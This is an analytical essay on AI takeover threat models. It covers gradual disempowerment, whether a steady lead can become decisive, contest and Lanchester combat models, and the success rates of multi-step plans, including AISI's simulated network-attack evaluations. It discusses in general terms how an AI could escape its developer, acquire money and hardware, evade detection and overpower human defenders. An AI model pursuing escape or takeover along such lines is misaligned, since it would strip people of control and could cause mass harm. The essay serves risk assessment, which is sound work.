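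In a 2025 post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit answered some earlier critics, complaining that thoughtful people who could discuss other AI risks kept avoiding the core of this one. That complaint does not apply to Jedlička, who addresses the mechanism directly and says what is missing from it.

Jedlička's history is only partly reassuring, however. He accepts that machine-breaking often had only a brief direct effect, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. The machine-breakers lost even though the state still needed human soldiers and taxpayers, and later protesters might face a state that needs neither. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why protest works, it is most likely to succeed early, when people have the least to protest about. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a decline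 interrupted by strikes, reforms and temporary recoveries could still end in the same loss of human influence.

### A slow cause with a sudden end

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh 2024, *Philosophical Studies*) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. On the decisive hypothesis, the danger comes from abrupt, large-scale events, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually make society less able to recover from shocks, until an event triggers an irreversible collapse.

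She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and household devices have given criminals a way into critical systems. People trust neither their governments nor each other. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, riots follow, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Any one of these problems might have been survivable on its own.

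So the accumulative hypothesis has a threshold too. Kasirzadeh compares the process to a glass that shatters under rising pressure, and refers to tipping points, past which a small disturbance can shift a whole system into another state. Even if the pressure rises steadily, the glass breaks at a particular moment. She does not try to locate the thresholds, which limits the idea's practical use.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption now spreads quickly. But the world recovered, so it is poor evidence for an irreversible collapse, which is the part of the hypothesis that most needs support.

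Her account and Kulveit's are different theories, though *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, puts both under "gradual loss of control". It defines this as a build-up that lasts until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Yet its worked example, which follows the disempowerment story, goes from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs and people who cannot afford to survive, and none of those steps has to be sudden.

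### No seizure of power, or no point of no return

The pessimistic accounts make a good case that people could lose control without an AI ever seizing it. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, no AI needs a decisive advantage, and there may be no winner. In Kulveit's scenario, the chance of winning a war hardly matters because nobody fights one. People still become less able to resist as strikes become less effective and governments stop needing their citizens' cooperation.

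Power that shifts by degrees can still pass a point of no return. Suppose a company's founder owns 70% of the voting shares and sells two percentage points a year. After ten years she has 50%, and a year later the other shareholders can outvote her if they vote together. Nobody has launched a takeover, and that year's sale was no bigger than the others, but she can no longer reverse a decision just by voting against it.

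Society may have nothing as definite as a 50% rule. In a discussion of Carlsmith's essay on first critical tries, one commenter suggested thinking of a loss of control as people finding it harder to keep the things they care about, possibly until they cannot have them at all. The founder could perhaps buy her shares back, but they might get more expensive every year. If the price rises smoothly, no day is obviously her last chance to act, and she may still end up unable to afford them.

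Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible", arguing that votes, strikes and revolts all get their force from human usefulness, which is disappearing. This explains why reversal would get harder, but whether it would become impossible depends on whether people could still switch the machines off or build others that served them better.

They propose tracking the share of output that comes from AI and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AIs. These figures could show that people were losing influence, and how fast, but they would be much less useful for judging how close people were to being unable to regain it. Two countries could have the same figures while only one could still run its power stations and hospitals without AI.

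## The case that steady progress can still end in a decisive lead

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single project or AI could become able to take over the world even if AI progress is steady. He put the chance of this at 30% or more, assuming that Paul Christiano was right to expect something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He was disputing the common argument that steady progress keeps power shared, because ideas spread through trade, hiring and theft, and so the leader always has rivals just behind who can combine.

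He did not expect a human group to use that ability. He worried that an AI with bad goals might take over from inside the leading project, with the advantage of the project's whole lead.

### Thirty years of progress in three

Kokotajlo claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. In a dogfight between planes built thirty years apart, the newer ones would be limited only by their ammunition. He estimates that if all of Germany in 1939 were sent back to 1910, it would be about 400 Elo points stronger than the rest of that world combined, which would give it roughly a 90% chance of winning.

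If technology moves ten times faster, thirty years of progress take three years, and if it moves a hundred times faster, they take 0.3 years, or a little under four months. So a lead of 0.3 to 3 years, which Kokotajlo thought fairly normal for technology projects, might be enough to take over the world.

Kokotajlo argues that a project only needs to keep more secrets than its rivals to get that far ahead, even if it doesn't out-invent everyone else. Suppose researchers everywhere have published 900 ideas, one project has 60 more that it keeps to itself, and another has 40. The first project works with 960 ideas and the second with 940, although neither may have contributed much to the 900. If having more ideas also makes it easier to find new ones, the gap grows.

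Keeping secrets takes security and money. Kokotajlo saw no reason why leaks and spying should become 10 to 100 times faster just because research did, since the people and institutions involved would be much the same. He also thought investors would wait for profits. In 2019 the AI company DeepMind had never made a profit and was costing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year.

England tried to hoard its early industrial technology, and failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo replies that secrets leak much more from an entire economy than from one company. He also thinks an alliance against the leader would struggle to share AI research, which he says depends on a few talented people talking face to face.

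In his story, the leading companies "go quiet" early on, and a one-year lead shrinks to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-age progress. But at 10 to 100 times the industrial-age rate, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, and the low end is far short of thirty. He seems to assume that progress has sped up further by then, so his conclusion depends heavily on how fast progress is when the lead is tested.

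### Germany without its supply lines

One reader objected that Germany's army would soon have stalled in 1910 because it relied on trade and industry that did not exist yet and had not stockpiled enough fuel and munitions to finish conquering western Europe. Kokotajlo thought the army could take western Europe before Germany's economy collapsed and then use the industry there. The reader answered that European industry in 1910 could not have made enough fuel or steel, so the tanks would have run out of fuel. Kokotajlo conceded that he was no historian and might be wrong.

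The same reader brought up the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The United States was overwhelmingly stronger, and most of the serious weapons in Afghanistan dated from a war that had ended in 1989, yet the invasion ended in political defeat for the Americans. Kokotajlo agreed about Afghanistan but was unsure what it implied for AI.

Both cases suggest that a side's chance of winning cannot be read directly from its lead in technology. The German example shows that advanced weapons may be useless without the economy that made them, and an AI would have the same problem if it surpassed the people who supply its chips and electricity but still depended on them. In Afghanistan, the stronger side could win battles but could not make the country do what it wanted with the effort and losses it was willing to accept.

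### The mistake in the argument

Kokotajlo himself later found a more serious problem. He had confused two measures of a project's lead: how many secret ideas it has, and how long its rivals would need to catch up. In his 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he recommended leaving his own essay out of a collection of the best posts of 2019.

Suppose each project gains about 100 new ideas a year, and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows, which puts its rivals three years behind. If research everywhere then becomes ten times faster, the rivals can find 300 ideas in less than four months. The leader is still 300 ideas ahead, but its lead in time has shrunk by nine-tenths.

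Before the speed-up, a decisive lead was thirty years' worth of ideas, or 3,000 ideas. At the new speed, 3,000 ideas take only three years to produce, as Kokotajlo had argued, but a leader that was three years ahead at the old speed still has only 300 that its rivals lack. To stay three years ahead, it would have to increase its secret ideas tenfold during the speed-up. Kokotajlo came to think this was almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century.

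He compares projects that keep all their ideas secret to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars equally, and the lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in such a fast-moving world, and that leads of that length are common now, but he no longer claimed that a project could easily keep one. A reader objected that steady progress could still produce a decisive lead. Kokotajlo agreed, but said his argument now supported almost the opposite conclusion, because the more widely progress is spread, the harder it is for anyone to stay far ahead.

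He saw some ways around the problem. He thought it would probably be enough for a single corporation to be doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A company, or the AIs running it, might also gain control of a government through lobbying and "skullduggery" without having to fight it. To his surprise, Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and doubted only that a smaller body, such as a company, could do so.

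The corrected argument therefore works only if one party produces a large share of the world's progress, or takes over somebody who does. The original was meant to work without this condition.

### When a lead feeds itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma of the American research organisation RAND asks when a lead would grow by itself. Sytsma models two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if its early lead in AI keeps widening the income gap until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance.

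Take the gap in the quality of the two blocs' AI, x, and the gap in how widely they use it, z. Once the initial head start has faded, and as long as neither bloc is short of chips, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in x = a·x + b·z

change in z = c·x + d·z

Here a and d describe how each gap changes on its own. If a is negative, the follower catches up by copying, and at −0.14 half the quality gap closes in about five years. If a is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI. The numbers b and c describe how each gap adds to the other, since wide use of AI yields data for improving it, and better AI has more uses.

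If a and d are both negative, the lead shrinks toward zero when b × c is smaller than a × d and grows when it is larger. With a and d both at −0.2, a × d is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, b × c is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If b and c are both 0.9, b × c is 0.81 and the leader pulls away, even though each gap would have closed on its own. The model has a tipping point even though nothing in it jumps, because a slight change in b or c near the boundary can turn a shrinking lead into a growing one.

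Sytsma simulated twenty years with 4,000 combinations of parameter values. The leader's income ended at least a hundred times the follower's in between 39% and 62% of them, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. About a fifth were combinations under which the lead fades.

These percentages depend heavily on what the model assumes about diffusion, the spread of technology from leader to follower. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, so in about five draws out of eight *a* was positive, meaning the gap in quality widened itself from the start. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive *a*. If about five-eighths of all runs had a positive *a*, nearly 80% of those reached a hundredfold gap, against only about 5% of the rest. So "40 to 60%" mostly reflects how much of the range lies above zero, and for a reader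 who expects AI to spread as earlier technologies did, the 5% figure is more relevant.

The top of the range comes from estimates of how much AI could speed up AI research, assuming that only the leader has automated it. Sytsma also assumes that the follower's catch-up rate stays the same however far behind it falls. He notes that if the rate rose with the gap, a lead that would otherwise grow forever would instead be very large but finite.

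He does not offer the results as forecasts. The model leaves out allies, third countries and military force, and it assumes that AI can do all human work and reliably does what its owners want. If the two blocs had equal populations, a hundredfold gap would give the leader 99% of their combined income. The leader would very likely turn some of this advantage into military power, though the follower might still have nuclear weapons.

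The simulations are more informative about timing. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma finds that the leader takes a median of about ten years to open a hundredfold gap when AI improves itself, and 14.5 years when the leader reinvests its income in hardware or learns from wide use. When the follower responded once the leader was five times richer, severe restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and research prevented a hundredfold gap in over 90% of the slower cases but only about 12% of the self-improving ones. Weak measures taken early generally worked better than strong ones taken late.

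### Rivals one step behind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any developer would get far enough ahead of its closest rivals to dominate them, even if it could dominate a country whose AI was much older. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a competitor can train its own model on the answers that the leader's model gives to paying customers.

They accept that an intelligence explosion, in which AIs build better AIs in rapid succession, could open a big gap. But they point out that developers moving so fast would be more likely to lose control of their AIs, in which case no human group would hold the advantage. This is a good reason for a government not to race, though it isn't reassuring about AI takeover, because the AIs that escaped control might then hold the advantage.

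### Is progress smooth?

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, combines many tests of AI models into one scale. In September 2026, Epoch found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 that month. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the pre-Astra trend.

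The seven-point gain took about two months, compared with half a year at the old pace. This could be the start of an acceleration or just one good model. Epoch's scores also shift a little between editions, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change of method intended to better estimate their uncertainty. Overall, the scores appear to rise fairly steadily, with occasional faster periods, which is the kind of progress Kokotajlo assumed. But an average over many tests could keep rising smoothly while one dangerous skill improved sharply.

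The research organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete 50% of the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the longer record. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The measure is therefore least reliable for the most capable models, and a jump in capability among them might not show up.

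### How long do leads last?

Public rankings suggest that AI companies hold only short leads over one another. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). That month, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A company that loses first place within weeks does not have a lead of nearly four months, the low end of Kokotajlo's range.

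The newest model is not always the most useful. In the newsletter *AI #197* in early December, thezvi called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but worse than before in many practical ways, and mostly kept using the older Claude Opus 5.5.

But rankings cover only the models that companies let outsiders test, and Kokotajlo's argument is about what they keep to themselves. Companies already restrict access to some models. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, only to organisations it has vetted, and OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. Public rankings would not show a much better model that a company used only for its own research.

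Gaps between countries have also narrowed. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a ranking based on users' preferences in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. Abiri's explanations include falling costs, openly released models, and researchers who take their expertise with them when they change jobs.

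These figures are old for this field, and the tests may overstate the convergence. On one test that Abiri cites, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year, but two models that both get nearly everything right will score about the same even if one is much more capable.

Hardware is much more concentrated than skill. By Epoch's count, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A country could match its rival's best model but lack the hardware to run nearly as many copies. In Sytsma's model, reinvesting income in hardware can produce a decisive advantage even if the technology spreads, though only 80 of his 4,000 runs reached a hundredfold gap that way.

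Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what a leader can keep from everyone else. In a 2026 test by Epoch, the open model GLM 5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. According to PYMNTS, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, which is usually harder than exploiting a flaw that somebody has already fixed. The two results suggest that the leading company can be well ahead while dangerous skills are already available to anyone, though they do not show how many months separate the models.

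### Four years with the only bomb

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. The monopoly did not give the United States control of the world, or even of Europe. Before it had a bomb, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on the eastern half of the continent and, in 1948, blockaded West Berlin.

This shows that a country can have a huge lead in the most powerful weapon of its time and not use it to take over. It is less clear whether the United States could have taken over, since it had few bombs at first and would have had to occupy an enormous country with a large army. Some American officers wanted to attack before the lead ran out, so the restraint was at least partly their leaders' choice. An AI might not make the same choice.

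The American nuclear monopoly also isn't much of a counterexample to Kokotajlo, since it lasted four years, far less than the thirty he thought necessary. He uses the case to show that stealing secrets does not close a gap at once, because the Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project and still needed four more years. But presumably much of that time went on mining uranium and building reactors. If AI made such work ten times faster for everyone, the same delay might last only five months. Kokotajlo later recognized that his argument had overlooked this effect.

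### From rivals to people

Nearly all this evidence is about one company's or country's lead over another. An AI's lead over people differs in ways that mostly favour the AI. A company that falls behind can hire the leader's researchers, copy its methods or steal its model, but people cannot copy an AI's abilities into their own heads. In the comparison with the cars, rival developers speed up along the same road, while people speed up only to the extent that AI helps them. A parliament that takes three years to pass a law may still take three years.

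People can use other AIs to defend themselves. An AI that escaped from the leading company would face rival companies' systems, along with older models that people still trusted, so the gap between developers partly determines how much help people would have. If the second-best AI is on people's side and only two months behind, it may be a strong defender, but if it is two years behind in a period of very fast progress, it may be of little use.

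The short leads in the public rankings are therefore mildly reassuring, provided that developers are not hiding much better models and that the AIs just behind the leader would side with people. They would be much less reassuring if progress sped up and one company did most of the research behind it. That company's AI could then become too powerful for people and other AIs to stop, even without a single large jump in ability.

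## How a small edge can decide a contest

How much a lead is worth depends on how the contest turns strength into results. Economists describe this with contest functions, the best known of which comes from Gordon Tullock's work on groups that compete for government favours. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same mathematics covers wars, elections, strikes and lawsuits. If *a* is the AI's strength and *h* is the strength of the people opposing it, Tullock's formula is:

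chance that the AI wins = a^m / (a^m + h^m)

Two equally strong sides each have a 50% chance of winning, and the exponent *m* determines how much an edge raises the stronger side's chance. The middle column of the table shows the AI's chance when it is 1.5 times as strong as people. The last column shows how long the AI's chance takes to rise from 10% to 90% if its strength relative to people's doubles every year. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

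| *m* | Chance of winning with a 1.5 to 1 edge | Time from a 10% to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 69% | 3.2 years |
| 10 | 98% | about 8 months |

The AI improves at the same pace in every row. When *m* is 1, people live for about six years alongside an AI that might or might not win, and they could see several attempts fail, but when *m* is 10, that period lasts only eight months. Someone who believes in a threshold and someone who thinks AI power rises by degrees could therefore agree about how fast AI is improving and disagree only about *m*.

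Luck lowers *m*. In one derivation of such formulas, each side's effort produces a partly random result, the better result wins, and *m* is higher when the results are less random. Repeating a contest reduces the role of luck. If the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning each engagement, and the war goes to whoever wins most of 101 engagements, the stronger side has about a 98% chance of winning the war. Raising *m* from 1 to 10 would improve its chances by the same amount.

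Reserves also lower *m*, because a side that loses the first clash can bring up more forces and change its tactics. A side with no reserves has no such chance after a surprise attack, so whatever edge the attacker has at that moment decides the contest. But surprise can also add luck, since an untried attack may not work.

Hirshleifer notes that the formula can also give each side's share of the prize. A result of 60% for the AI would then leave people with 40%, and neither side would have won outright. Whether the prize can be split this way depends partly on how alike the targets are. If a thousand companies all run different software, a slightly better attacker breaks into slightly more of them. If they all run the same software, the attacker gets into none of them until it finds a flaw, and then into all of them, so this kind of attack has a very high *m*.

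Hirshleifer was mainly interested in a second formula, in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' strengths instead of the ratio. (Elo ratings in chess work this way.) If both sides grow tenfold, from 15 against 10 to 150 against 100, their chances stay the same under the ratio formula. Under the difference formula, with a constant that Hirshleifer uses in his examples, the weaker side's chance falls from 45% to 12%.

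He thought the ratio formula suited open battlefields, where both sides have full information and their weapons keep working, and the difference formula suited conflicts in which the losers have places to hide and the winner gets tired or distracted. A conflict with an AI may fit the second description only in part, because people would have places to hide but the AI may not get tired. Under the ratio formula, a side that doesn't resist loses everything, but under the difference formula it keeps something. In one of his examples of the difference formula, one side values the prize a quarter as much as the other does, and it gives up without a fight but still keeps about 7% of the prize.

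### What winning costs

Neither formula shows how much the winner loses along the way. For that, military analysts often start with equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. In the best-known version, every fighter can aim at any enemy, so each side's losses per minute are proportional to the number of enemies still shooting. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, shows that a side's fighting strength is then its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. This is Lanchester's square law. If the two sides have equal quality and the attackers win, it gives:

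survivors² = attackers² − defenders²

If 99 attackers fight 100 defenders, all the attackers die and 14 defenders survive. If 101 attack, they win and 14 of them survive. A force of 120 wins and loses about 54, a force of 200 loses about 27, and a force of 1,000 loses about 5. Once the attackers have a large majority, doubling their numbers roughly halves their losses, but the losses never reach zero.

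So the winner changes suddenly at 100, but the AI's losses are highest just past that point and fall smoothly as its force grows. An AI with 101 fighters would have a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense, but would lose 87 of them by using it. In this model, contrary to the full threshold view, human opposition still matters after the AI becomes able to win.

Lanchester also had a linear law, for fighting in which the larger side cannot concentrate its numbers. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes it as a series of one-on-one duels. If the fighters are of equal quality, each defender takes one attacker with them, so against 100 defenders, a force of 120, 200 or 1,000 attackers loses 100. The larger side still wins, but adding fighters does not reduce its losses. Using better fighters does. If each attacker is worth ten defenders, the attackers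 lose about 10. An AI that could cheaply make more copies of its fighting machines would therefore reduce its losses under the square law, but not under the linear one.

The linear law also fits artillery that fires blindly into an area. The gunners' strength falls as the enemy spreads out, which is why MacKay suggests hiding and dispersing tanks so the other side cannot aim.

In a war against an AI, people would probably start with greater numbers, but the AI might have the better fighters. The square law gives more weight to numbers than to the quality of the fighters. In MacKay's example, one army is twice as large as the other, but each fighter in the smaller army is three times as effective. The larger army wins, because two squared is more than three. But if the smaller army can split the larger one in half and fight the halves one after the other, it destroys both halves and keeps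 nearly 60% of its force. Countries could therefore lose a war if each defended only itself, even if they would have won by fighting together.

Numbers also count for less if most of the larger side cannot join the fight. MacKay gives a variant of the equations for a small, far superior force surrounded by easy targets. If ten machines, each 600 times as effective as a person, fight 1,000 people, the people win easily under the square law. In the variant, only about 50 people are left by the time five machines have been lost, and the other five machines then win even if everyone left can shoot at them.

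Lanchester's equations fit real battles rather badly. MacKay reports that researchers who estimated the exponents from the data got very different answers for different battles, so the equations are little use for predicting any particular one. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes the poor fit to chance, which the basic equations leave out. Similarly, Hirshleifer notes that his ratio formula becomes Lanchester's model when *m* is infinite and the larger force is certain to win.

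The smooth fall in losses also depends on the defenders doing less harm as their numbers drop. A country with nuclear missiles could still do enormous harm after losing nearly every battle. The AI's expected losses would stay high until it found a way to disable the missiles, then fall abruptly. That could happen before the AI became able to win, or long after.

### Plans with many steps

A takeover might be a long plan rather than a battle. The AI might have to escape its developer's computers, obtain money and hardware, and avoid being caught. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and any failure ruins the plan, a plan with *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. An AI with a 95% chance of success at each step completes a 100-step plan about 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time.

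*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to explain why small gains in accuracy can matter so much. An AI that is 95% accurate on each step has an even chance of completing about 14 steps in a row. At 99% accuracy, that rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, to about 693. Tests of single steps, however, would show an AI that was already good and improving more and more slowly.

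This looks like a sharp threshold partly because we are counting successes instead of failures. To raise the chance of completing a plan from 10% to 90%, the failure rate per step has to fall about twenty-two-fold, which is about four and a half halvings. The number of halvings is about the same for any reasonably long plan, though a longer plan becomes feasible only at a lower failure rate.

How long four and a half halvings take is partly an empirical question. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that AI results on METR's tasks roughly fit a constant chance of failure for every minute the task would take a person. If an AI has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it then has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. On this assumption, the failure rate halves each time the length of task an AI can complete doubles.

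The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI, estimates that that length has doubled every 4.2 months on METR's software tasks since late 2024 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, May 2026). At that pace, an AI would go from a 10% to a 90% chance of completing a given plan in about nineteen months.

Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. That assumption predicts that the tasks an AI can complete 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it can complete 50% of the time, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found them to be a quarter to a sixth as long. Ord writes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a reanalysis by Hamilton (2026) convinced him that the failure rate falls as a task continues. With the typical value from Hamilton's analysis,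 the climb from 10% to 90% would take about thirty-one months. Estimates for very high success rates are even less certain, because Ord says that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of twenty in the length of task an AI can complete 99% of the time.

But average results over many tasks can hide sudden changes on individual ones. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the pattern Hamilton found could come from mixing easy and hard tasks of the same length. An AI that masters such tasks one after another will improve gradually on average, even if it goes quickly from failure to success on each one.

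Repeated attempts at the same task offer some evidence of this. Zhao cites a finding that all of a model's attempts at one of METR's tasks had the same result in 83% of cases, against about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Zhao's own analysis suggests that failure rates do not fall during a task for five leading models. That result rests on assumptions that nobody can check with METR's data, and it is less clear in the newer version of the tests.

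An AI trying to take over needs only one plan that works. Its chance of carrying out that plan could rise much faster than its average score on tasks of similar length.

### Recovering from mistakes

The simple formula also assumes that a single mistake makes the whole task fail. If the AI that gets 95% of steps right can notice a failure and retry once, its success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.6% to about 78%. A second retry raises that chance to about 99%.

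People seem to benefit from something like this. Ord points out that people in METR's data succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at twelve hours, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Perhaps they were better at correcting earlier mistakes, though Ord notes that mixing people of different ability would produce a similar pattern. METR's researchers read failed AI attempts and saw that a newer model adapted to its mistakes much more often than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked.

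Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first word, but even the best in the main comparison was getting the total right less than half the time within 15 words. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier answers, the models made more new errors. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

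Retries help much less if some failures alert defenders. If one failure in ten ends the attempt, the AI has about a 59% chance of completing 100 steps, even with unlimited retries after the other failures. Defenders therefore don't have to block every step, as long as they notice some of the failures and respond before the next attempt.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI has tested models on a long plan of roughly this kind, a simulated attack on a company's network called The Last Ones. AISI estimates that its 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

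By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which averaged around 22 steps according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, completed it in 3 of 10. So as the average rose from half the steps to about two-thirds, models went from completing no attacks to completing three in ten.

If every step had been equally hard and any failure had ended the run, averages of 16 and 22 steps would imply complete attacks in about 22% and 46% of runs. The actual figures were 0% and 30%. Ten runs are too few to rule out these assumptions, but the steps probably varied in difficulty.

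In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the model GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI said such results do not show whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or cannot keep a long plan going. If the obstacle is one hard step, a model that learned that step could suddenly get much further without improving at anything else.

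The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an attacker could fail and retry with almost no consequences. AISI then built Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no route deliberately left open for the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

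Going from no successes to all successes looks very much like a threshold. But three models are too few to show how narrow it is, because a model halfway between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra might have succeeded half the time. The median cost of an attack also kept falling after the success rate reached its maximum, from $429 for GPT-6 Astra to $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Similarly, in Lanchester's battles, a growing advantage makes victory certain before it makes losses small, though here the attacker spent money on computing instead of suffering harm from defenders.

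AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. There were also no human defenders. A good security team might have ended the attack after one of the models' failed experiments.

### When winnings feed the next fight

At a tipping point, as in Sytsma's model, very small differences lead to opposite outcomes, whereas on a steep curve a very slightly stronger AI has only a slightly better chance of winning. A tipping point can arise when the winner of one round uses what it has won to fight the next.

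Hirshleifer's ratio formula describes a single contest, but it takes only one more line to add this feedback. Let *r* be the AI's resources divided by people's. In each round, the two sides divide everything between them in the proportions that the formula gives, then fight again with what they have. The ratio changes as follows:

next r = r^m

When *m* is 2, the tipping point is at equality. After five rounds, an AI that started with 10% more than people has 21 times as much as they do, while one that started with 10% less has about 3% as much.

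When *m* is 0.5, extra strength brings diminishing returns and the tipping point disappears. A fourfold lead shrinks to twofold after one round and to about 9% after four. When *m* is 1, leads stay the same.

A contest near a tipping point can look balanced for a long time. If the AI starts with 50.1% of all resources and *m* is 2, it has about 53% after five rounds, when most people would probably still call the sides evenly matched, and 98% after ten.

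Few real conflicts put everything at stake in every round. If only a fraction of all resources is at stake each round and the two sides split the rest equally, a small lead grows only when *m* times that fraction is more than 1. With *m* at 2 and 40% at stake, the lead fades. With 60% at stake, it grows until the leader holds about 72% of all resources, then levels off. That would be a tipping point without total defeat, similar to the future Barnett hopes for.

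So a lot depends on what an AI could capture and how much that would help it in the next round. Stolen money is useful immediately. Territory may take more effort to guard than it is worth, and each extra data centre may add less than the one before. After each loss, defenders might also disconnect or better protect what they had left, making the next round harder for the AI even though it had more resources.

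## Where attack could outrun defence, and what AI still needs from people

An AI that keeps getting stronger may face defenders who are improving just as fast. Whether it outpaces them depends partly on the offence-defence balance, an idea that political scientists mostly trace to a 1978 article by Robert Jervis. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, note that Jervis considered both the advantage of moving first and what each side's spending achieves.

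Jervis also asked whether a country's rivals can tell its offensive forces from its defensive ones, according to a summary that Cunningham (2025) quotes. A fortress is clearly defensive, but a program that finds software flaws is equally useful for exploiting them and for fixing them. People watching an AI search for flaws could not tell from the search alone whether it was preparing to break in or to make repairs.

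Technology is only one influence on the balance between attack and defence. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera adds military doctrine, geography, social structure and alliances. An alliance between countries could therefore raise the level of skill an AI would need to attack them successfully. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt. 1* argues that technologies need not inherently favour either side, and that a defensive technology, such as a missile defence system, can make the world less stable.

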